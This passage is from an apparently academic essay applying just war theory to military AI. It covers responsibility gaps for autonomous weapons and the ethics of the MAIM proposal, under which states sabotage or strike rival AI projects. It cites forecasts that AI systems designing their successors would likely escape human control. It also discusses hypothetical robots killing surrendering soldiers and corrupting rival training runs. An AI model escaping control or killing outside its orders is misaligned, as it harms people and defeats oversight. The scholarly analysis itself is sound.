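The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Sparrow supports it by saying that when an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions". But one person's guilt doesn't rule out another's. If a customer tells a shopkeeper that he will shoot his wife, and the shopkeeper sells him the rifle he then uses to do it, both are to blame for her death.

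Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's example of child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries for some 25 years, and they have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They agree that children's actions can sometimes create a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out to kill, which is what an army does with a robot.

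Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues similarly from the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green fully to blame, but also blames the superiors who left him armed. He argues that a commander who sends out a capable weapon that has no moral understanding is responsible in the same way, and must restrict where, when and against what it operates. The US Navy had to set such limits on Captor, a Cold War mine that recognised submarines by their sound and fired a torpedo at them. Sparrow worried that holding commanders responsible in this way would be unfair to them, but Schieman holds them responsible even if it is.

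This works when there were warnings, as there were with Green. But if the robot had passed every test and the commander had taken every sensible precaution, the commander would still be answerable for taking the risk, yet the risk may have been reasonable. It is then hard to see why he or she would deserve blame for a massacre. Schieman shows that most robot crimes, but not necessarily all, would leave someone to blame.

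Spreading responsibility along the chain of command creates another difficulty, because each person can point to the next. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) describes how responsibility becomes spread among designers, operators and policymakers. Chateigner proposes that armies name the people who must account for particular decisions and have auditors test the systems against benchmarks the developers have not seen, but concludes from eight cases between 1988 and 2025 that no single safeguard is enough. Naming people in advance makes it clear who has to explain what happened, but the person named may have done nothing wrong.

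### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that neither the programmers nor the machine can fairly be held responsible, and that it is unfair simply to assign the blame to a commander. They reject his assumption that no other possibility remains. Before any robot is deployed, a president or general could publicly accept responsibility for whatever the robots do. They call this a "blank check" and compare it to the position of a ship's captain, who takes the blame for officers' actions as part of the job. If nobody is willing to accept that responsibility, they argue, the robots should not be deployed.

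The proposal would give one powerful person a strong reason to insist on thorough testing. But consent probably cannot make someone guilty. If a legal system let a father serve his son's sentence for murder, the father would still not be a murderer. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their mechanism resembles scapegoating and argue that informed consent makes it fair. It may be fair to the person who signs, but the relatives of the dead soldiers wanted to know who had wronged them, and the mechanism only gives them someone who agreed to take the blame. If the signatory does deserve blame, it must be for deploying the robots recklessly, and that would be true even without a signature.

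A few writers would punish the robot itself. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, cited in Crootof's *War Torts* (2016), argues that courts could convict robots much as they convict people and corporations. Champagne and Tonkens answer that a fine on a corporation hurts its owners and employees, whereas punishing a robot hurts nobody in this way. They also consider Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven's proposal to reprogram robots that offend, and reply that this might prevent further crimes but does nothing about the one already committed. Sparrow's fourth premise depends on the view that punishment must involve suffering, which people who think its purpose is to deter may not share. But they would have to explain how destroying one robot could deter the others, when engineers could change the software in all of them.

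### Is responsibility the right question?

Simpson and Müller mainly attack the first premise. They point out that we already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level, which is the reliability required once cost and danger have been weighed. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, and people still build bridges despite that risk.

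They would treat military robots the same way. Governments would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robots only in approved conditions. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their duty and a robot still killed a civilian, no one would be to blame.

The obvious objection is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while enemy civilians have not agreed to the use of the robots and seem to gain nothing from them. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which twenty million people each face a small risk of death and a government can choose between several ways of reducing it.

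| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but a million people can complain that the government has made them five times more likely to die for the sake of the rest. Policy G benefits people unequally but leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think that using robots would resemble G if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. The attacker's soldiers would face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less than they do from human soldiers. They therefore favor regulating robots over banning them, on two conditions. Robots must endanger civilians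 less than an all-human army would, and the danger must be as low as the technology allows.

This is the best reply to Sparrow for weapons that malfunction, but it depends on comparing the robots with a human army fighting the same war. That comparison is reasonable for a country defending itself. But the civilians of an invaded country were entitled not to be attacked at all, so the invader cannot claim credit for using safer weapons. Walzer, who judges how a war is fought separately from its cause, could accept the comparison, but McMahan could not. Another problem, a practical one, is that the government that sets the tolerance level is not the one whose civilians will die if it is too lax.

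The analogy with bridges does not fit Sparrow's example very well either, because his robot kills the surrendering soldiers for a reason, not through a malfunction. Simpson and Müller say that their responsibility gap arises at a lower level of autonomy than Sparrow's. For machines as independent as his robot, they rely on their argument about Kony.

### Do today's weapons create a gap?

Champagne and Tonkens stress that Sparrow's argument covers few machines. The robot must be sophisticated enough to choose its own ends but unable to feel pain or pleasure, and they thought no existing military robot came close. Sparrow accepted in 2007 that existing weapons raised no new problem of responsibility. The July 2026 strike raises no new problem either, because people had decided so much before the launch.

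Sparrow saw a milder version of the problem in weapons that a human controls. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a computer to identify other aircraft as friends or enemies, with no time to check. If the computer is wrong, it is not obvious that the pilot is to blame. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* raises the same worry when it asks whether operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices".

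*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, calls much of the anxiety about military AI misplaced. It argues that AI adds to the distance that artillery and strategic bombing had already put between those who use force and those who suffer it. The paper seems right about moral blame for the weapons now in use, because a machine would have to be much more independent than these before its choices could excuse the people who sent it. But even a fairly simple machine can create a gap in criminal responsibility.

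### From moral blame to criminal guilt

A person can deserve moral blame for carelessness, but carelessness alone is usually not enough for a war crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing an attack from being legally responsible for it, which requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Prosecutors will find these hard to prove when the weapon misinterpreted sensor data or broke down.

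Crootof points out that responsibility would still be easy to assign in many cases. An officer who programs a weapon to kill prisoners is guilty, and so is one who recklessly sends a weapon into a city when it cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Her hard case is an armed vessel that patrols a set area for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship without anyone intending it or being reckless. This could happen even if the vessel had no beliefs or desires, since it only has to be unpredictable, as in Matthias's original definition.

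Prosecutors might try to use the doctrine of command responsibility, under which superiors can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities his troops committed in Manila. Schieman reads the case as showing that commanders are responsible for crimes they should have known about. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes superiors liable if they had information that should have enabled them to see that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a crime.

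Crootof gives three reasons why the doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit. First, it requires a crime by the subordinate, and a machine can't commit one because it can't act wilfully. Second, it requires the commander to have effective control over the subordinate, including the power to punish. Third, it requires that the commander had some warning. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that commanders must have received information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", and later courts have rejected the stricter approach used against Yamashita. Knowing that autonomous weapons are sometimes unpredictable is not enough, since every commander knows the same about soldiers.

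This also weakens the blank check as a basis for prosecution. The Red Cross defines a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". Someone who accepts responsibility for everything a robot might do seems to fit this definition, but in a sense so does anyone who sends young men into battle with rifles. Courts could close the gap by convicting commanders for mere negligence. Crootof opposes this because war crimes law is already fragile, and she thinks convicting people who are not seriously guilty would damage its legitimacy.

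### What victims are owed when no one is guilty

*Jus post bellum* includes both trials and reparation. Reparation, unlike a just conviction, does not require a guilty person, and Crootof's proposal for "war torts" relies on this difference. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the laws of war for which a state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty. Under her proposal, if a state's autonomous weapon killed surrendering soldiers, the state would have to pay their families even if every programmer and officer had behaved well.

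She argues that liability for these weapons should be strict, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Victims often could not get the evidence to prove it, and under a negligence rule they would go uncompensated for accidents that were nobody's fault. Domestic courts already apply strict liability to some activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Strict liability also affects how often people do dangerous things. Under a negligence rule, a state that took reasonable care could deploy as many robots as it liked without paying for the accidents, whereas under strict liability each additional deployment would carry a potential cost.

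The idea has a firm basis in existing law. In *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, Reisman cites the Hague Convention of 1907, which made states liable for compensation if they broke the rules of war, and a 1928 judgment by the Permanent Court of International Justice that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of an illegal act. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) later proposed that states should also pay for lawful acts that harm civilians. That would cover bystanders killed in a proportionate attack on a legitimate target, for whom the law currently provides no claim.

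Crootof's best example of how this might work is the *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. By her account, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the plane as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting it was no threat. The United States offered compensation soon afterwards and in 1996 agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof infers that states may be willing to pay if paying does not brand them as criminals.

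The case is also a warning, because people on the ship did make a decision, and the settlement may have made it easier not to examine that decision closely. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishment gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned and helps avoid collective blame. Compensation does neither, and the money comes from taxpayers who had no say in the attack. So war torts should supplement prosecutions, as Crootof intends, and a state that pays should also have to investigate and publish what it finds. Sparrow said relatives were owed an explanation, which a state can give even if nobody is guilty.

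It is less clear who would make a state pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and when Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction in general. China, France, Russia and the United States did not. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, notes that states now tend to set up a separate body for each crisis, such as the claims commission then proposed for Ukraine, and that each body helps only the victims of one politically prominent war.

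Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has a more basic objection to such schemes. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she complains that most work on the responsibility gap has become work on making weapons comply with the law, although "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and sees it as a relation between people, in which those who use force answer to those they harm as human beings and not as data points. She thinks we should ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. She had already argued in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethics was disappearing from warfare fought at machine speed.

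Her objection applies to Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels as well as to Chateigner's audits, since a weapon could pass every test and still be used in an unjust war. The objection is weaker against war torts, because strict liability gives a state a reason to ask whether it should use the weapon at all. But a rich government could treat compensation as a running cost, and Schwarz is right that compensating for deaths does not show that anyone was entitled to kill.

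## Attacking a rival's AI project: can prevention be just?

The weapons discussed so far raise moral questions when armies use them, but an AI project may raise them much earlier, because a rival government might try to stop it before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that governments will do this and think the threat could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They write about superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

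### What MAIM threatens

The proposal responds to two fears. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could gain a "strategic monopoly" and leave every other state at its mercy. A state that built it and lost control could endanger everyone, including its own people. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expected. Their options escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

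"Superintelligence Strategy" expects stability because sabotage is much easier than defence. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. A government that understands this has little reason to gamble on a project its rivals can ruin. To keep the threat from leading to war, the paper recommends that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. The standoff is meant to buy time, not to last for decades.

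MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because the victim of an attack could destroy the attacker. But nuclear deterrence threatens force in reply to an attack, while MAIM threatens force against research and construction. A nuclear power can stay safe by not firing its missiles, whereas a state under MAIM has to stop building AI that it may also want for medicine and industry, and its rivals have to judge from intelligence reports whether it has gone too far. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the result as "hyperactive" mutual destruction with a relentless danger of pre-emptive action. Strictly, most of that action would be preventive, because the threat would not yet be imminent.

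How likely is such an attack? Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They identify four variables:

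- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the various means of prevention would work
- what those means would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes a finding that the danger of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

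Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely overall, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is a problem for MAIM, in which a state strikes because it fears being dominated. A leading state that attacks to stop others catching up is protecting its own dominance, and that is no better a cause for war than enlarging an empire, which Vitoria ruled out. Burdette and Demelash also want data centres dispersed and hardened so that attacking them is less tempting, whereas MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

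### When may a state strike first?

Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, gave the strictest answer in 1841, arguing that a state may strike first only when the need is immediate and leaves no time to deliberate. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, finds this too narrow and replaces imminent attack with "sufficient threat". A threat is sufficient, in his view, when a rival has shown a manifest intent to injure, is preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

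Walzer's model of a justified first strike is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which he calls "a clear case of legitimate anticipation". In May, Egypt massed troops in Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel struck on 5 June. Walzer concedes that Egypt probably did not intend to start a war, since Nasser would have been happy to keep the straits closed and his army on the border without fighting. But Egypt could leave its regular troops there indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long.

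He has since described the case differently, telling Haaretz (2026) that a state strikes pre-emptively when it knows beyond any doubt that an attack is imminent, and giving 1967 as his example. His own history of the crisis doesn't support that example. The older standard is also more useful here, because hardly any AI project could meet the newer one.

Walzer rejects wars to preserve the balance of power. He opposed an invasion of Iraq in *No Strikes*, a 2002 article in The New Republic, where he imagined a prime minister who says that a rival across the river is developing new weapons and that the only solution is to attack "while we still can". The case for bombing a rival's data centre is very similar. Walzer answers that the danger is distant and speculative, while the harms of war are "near, certain, and usually terrible". The worried country could negotiate, match its rival's work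 or look for allies. In his book, he adds that a preventive attack kills soldiers who were not threatening anyone.

Walzer is less sure about Iraq's Osirak reactor. Fourteen Israeli fighter jets attacked it on 7 June 1981 (Ruys 2018, *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*). Walzer suggests that weapons of mass destruction may have narrowed the gap between pre-emption and prevention. Iraq was not about to attack, but bombing the reactor once it was running would have endangered civilians for miles around, so it was "a question of now or never". He also notes that Iraq was formally at war with Israel and openly hostile, and he never quite says that the raid was just. Another reason for caution comes from *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), in which the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret weapons programme.

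Defenders of the 2026 war with Iran made a similar argument. Regent University's *US-Israel war with Iran* cites the American belief that Iran was building short-range missiles so that nobody could attack its nuclear programme later. But Morkevicius (2026) reports in *'Just war' has guided Catholic thinking on conflict for centuries* that Pentagon officials told Congress the threat was not imminent, and that Oman's foreign minister, who had hosted talks that month, thought peace "had briefly appeared really possible".

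Others argue that the war was not a first strike. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who said that Iran had been at war with the United States since 1979. Egypt made a similar claim about Israel in 1967. Walzer's reply, that if a state of war already exists the other side may strike first too, applies to both cases. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* describes a consensus among international lawyers that the attack was a war of aggression. In November, Schmitt judged in *The Iran War* (2026) that the United States was losing the war despite having won nearly every military engagement.

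### Domination and loss of control

If a government fears that a rival will use AI to dominate it, Walzer's first condition, manifest intent, is hard to meet because people build powerful AI for many reasons, most of them commercial. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, so there may be no single national intention. Walzer also says that boastful leaders don't amount to a threat, and neither does an ordinary arms race unless it breaks an agreed limit. A government project whose declared aim was a strategic monopoly would come closer to showing manifest intent, but wanting supremacy is still different from planning an attack.

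Preparation is hard to recognise too. Tanks massed on a border have few peaceful uses, but the same chips can train a model that designs drugs or one that designs missiles. MAIM's case is strongest on the third condition. If a lead in AI could become permanent within months, a state that waited for clear proof of hostility might wait until it could no longer defend itself. But this argument depends on a forecast. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, debates whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance. A country whose nuclear missiles still work isn't at anyone's mercy. On present evidence, the fear of domination might meet the third condition, but Walzer requires all three.

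The fear that a builder will lose control is different because the builder intends no harm, so Walzer's first condition is not met. But it seems wrong that a state should have to accept any danger, however great, because the people causing it mean well. McMahan's account of liability handles this case better because it requires responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm, not malice. He has argued that even a careful driver whose car swerves towards a pedestrian is liable to defensive force, because the driver chose to do something with a known risk. Builders who ignore serious warnings have a weaker defence than that driver.

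Fear of an accident is also a better reason to act than fear of a rival's power, because stopping the project would protect the builder's own citizens. But persuasion is more promising when the builder has good intentions, since a government that doesn't want a catastrophe has good reason to look at evidence that it is about to cause one. And a state running the same kind of project at the same speed has little standing to bomb someone else's for being reckless.

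### Are data centres and researchers liable to attack?

Drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, during the Iran war. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says three were hit and calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. Just Security, however, thought it unclear whether the drone that damaged the Bahrain data centre was aimed at it. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. The digital rights group SMEX goes further and says data centres should never be lawful targets. SMEX also cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

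SMEX's rule seems too broad, because an army at war may surely attack a computer directing missiles against it. But a data centre training a future system does not yet contribute to military action, so the principle of discrimination would protect it. The same building may also house hospital records and payment systems. An attacker would have to show that the project was a grave enough wrong to justify force, which is a question of just cause.

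Attacking researchers is even harder to justify. Walzer's exception for munitions workers applies only during a war. Under McMahan's theory, a director who has seen good evidence of a catastrophic risk and orders the work to continue might be liable to attack. A cleaner or an engineer working on translation in the same building would not be. Many researchers also honestly disagree about how great the danger is. Even killing the director would be wrong if disabling the machines would work as well, and it might achieve little because many other people would know how to continue the work.

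### Is force the last resort?

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would restrict, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of cheating. This is a good argument against an unverified treaty. But they also describe AI inspectors that could check a rival's project and report whether it complied, without revealing its code. If such inspections could work, a government should propose them before it sabotages a rival's project.

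Walzer took a similar view of Iraq in 2002. He thought inspections backed by a credible threat of force were far better than an invasion, and that a war to enforce them in the 1990s would have been just. His remark about arms races supports the same approach. An agreed limit on AI might remove the danger, and a secret violation would provide some of the evidence of hostile intent that is now missing. But Iraq had to accept inspectors because it had lost a war of aggression. Neither China nor the United States would let the other impose inspections, so they would have to agree to inspect each other.

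There are less drastic proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a competitor, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Either proposal could be a step towards a treaty between rival states. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes.

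A government need not exhaust every option to meet the test of last resort, and Walzer accepted that Israel could not negotiate indefinitely in 1967. But Israel spent weeks looking for a diplomatic solution, and no government has yet made a comparable effort to agree on limits to AI. Until one does, an attack would fail this test unless the danger were so close that there was no time to negotiate.

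### How much would proportionality allow?

People who believe that AI could kill everyone may think that any harm is justified to prevent it. In an invented example, a strike on an AI project has a 5% risk of starting a war that kills 10 million people. The expected death toll is 0.05 × 10 million, or 500,000. Dividing this by the number of deaths the strike might prevent gives the chance of success at which expected deaths prevented equal expected deaths caused.

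| Deaths averted if the strike succeeds | Expected deaths from the strike | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 500,000 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 8 billion | 500,000 | about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,000 |

"Success" here means that the project would otherwise have caused the catastrophe and that the strike prevents it. If everyone's life is at stake, proportionality alone permits the attack on very slight evidence. It also permits the rival to attack, since the rival may have its own suspicions about the first state's laboratories. Once the rival knows that the first state reasons this way, it has an extra reason to strike first.

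The sum also leaves out the chance that the strike makes AI more dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it drives the rival to rush an unsafe system in secret, and that this system kills 8 billion people. That adds 800,000 expected deaths, more than the war itself would cause. Nobody can estimate chances this small, so a government could pick a number that justifies the strike or one that rules it out.

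Those who favour prevention can reply that the chances are not small. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a full-speed "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design their successors without human help, and conclude that "losing control is highly likely". If a project had even a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a strike had a 10% chance of stopping it, the strike would avert 80 million expected deaths and cause 500,000. Defenders can add that states normally have to wait for an imminent attack because they usually have other ways to protect themselves until then. If the last chance to stop a disaster comes before the disaster is imminent, waiting serves no purpose. Walzer accepts something like this in his "now or never" argument about the reactor.

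The reply is strong enough to defeat an absolute ban on prevention, but it makes the case for any particular attack depend on the evidence. People outside the attacking government would have to be able to check the 10% estimate before anyone could reasonably accept it. The strike would also have to end the danger, not merely delay it. Morkevicius points out that the knowledge needed to rebuild Iran's nuclear programme survived the bombing. A preventive attack might be just if a particular project were demonstrably close to catastrophe, its builders had refused inspection, and limited force would probably stop it. Those conditions could be met, but they are far narrower than MAIM's threat against any bid for dominance.

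### Force short of war

Most of the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder would not kill anyone. Its model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Walzer prefers measures short of war whenever they promise to be nearly as effective as war. He also warns against treating every hostile act as a sign that war is coming, since limited violence may be "an essay in restraint". In a 2006 preface to his book, he suggested that such force needs its own rules, which he called *jus ad vim*. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed the idea in 2013 and added a probability of escalation test, which forbids states from using limited force that is likely to lead to war.

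Corrupting a training run is easier to justify than bombing the building that houses it. But the victim decides whether to treat it as an act of war, and may misjudge who did it. Hendrycks and his co-authors see an advantage in sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault, but a threat that nobody notices can't deter anyone, and citizens can't hold a government to account for an operation they don't know about. Tampering might even leave the rival with a system that is harder to control. And because sabotage is cheap and risks few of the attacker's own people, governments may be tempted to use it too early, as critics fear they will with autonomous weapons. Stuxnet also failed to settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, which was among the reasons the United States gave for war in 2026.

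### Duties when arming

The tests for resorting to war give little guidance on how states should behave while they are building weapons. In *Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons* (2023), Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic use the term *jus ante bellum* for the ethics of preparing for war, and propose two duties. Before a state deploys an AI-enabled weapon, it must test the weapon rigorously and review whether it can comply with the law. It must also develop such weapons in the ways least likely to frighten other states into deploying their own without enough testing. The second duty would require a government to consider how its work looks to its rivals, even if its intentions are good.

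They wrote about weapons, but the second duty applies just as well to a race for superintelligence. A government that boasts that it will dominate, or hides its largest projects, gives its rivals the fears that MAIM relies on. It could reduce those fears by accepting limits and letting outsiders verify them, though openness has risks, because whatever inspectors learn may also help spies and saboteurs. Hardening a data centre makes an attack less tempting, but a rival may see it as preparation for a bid for dominance, so a state that does this should offer inspections at the same time. If it refuses, it fails in its duty to its rivals, but that failure alone does not give them a right to attack.
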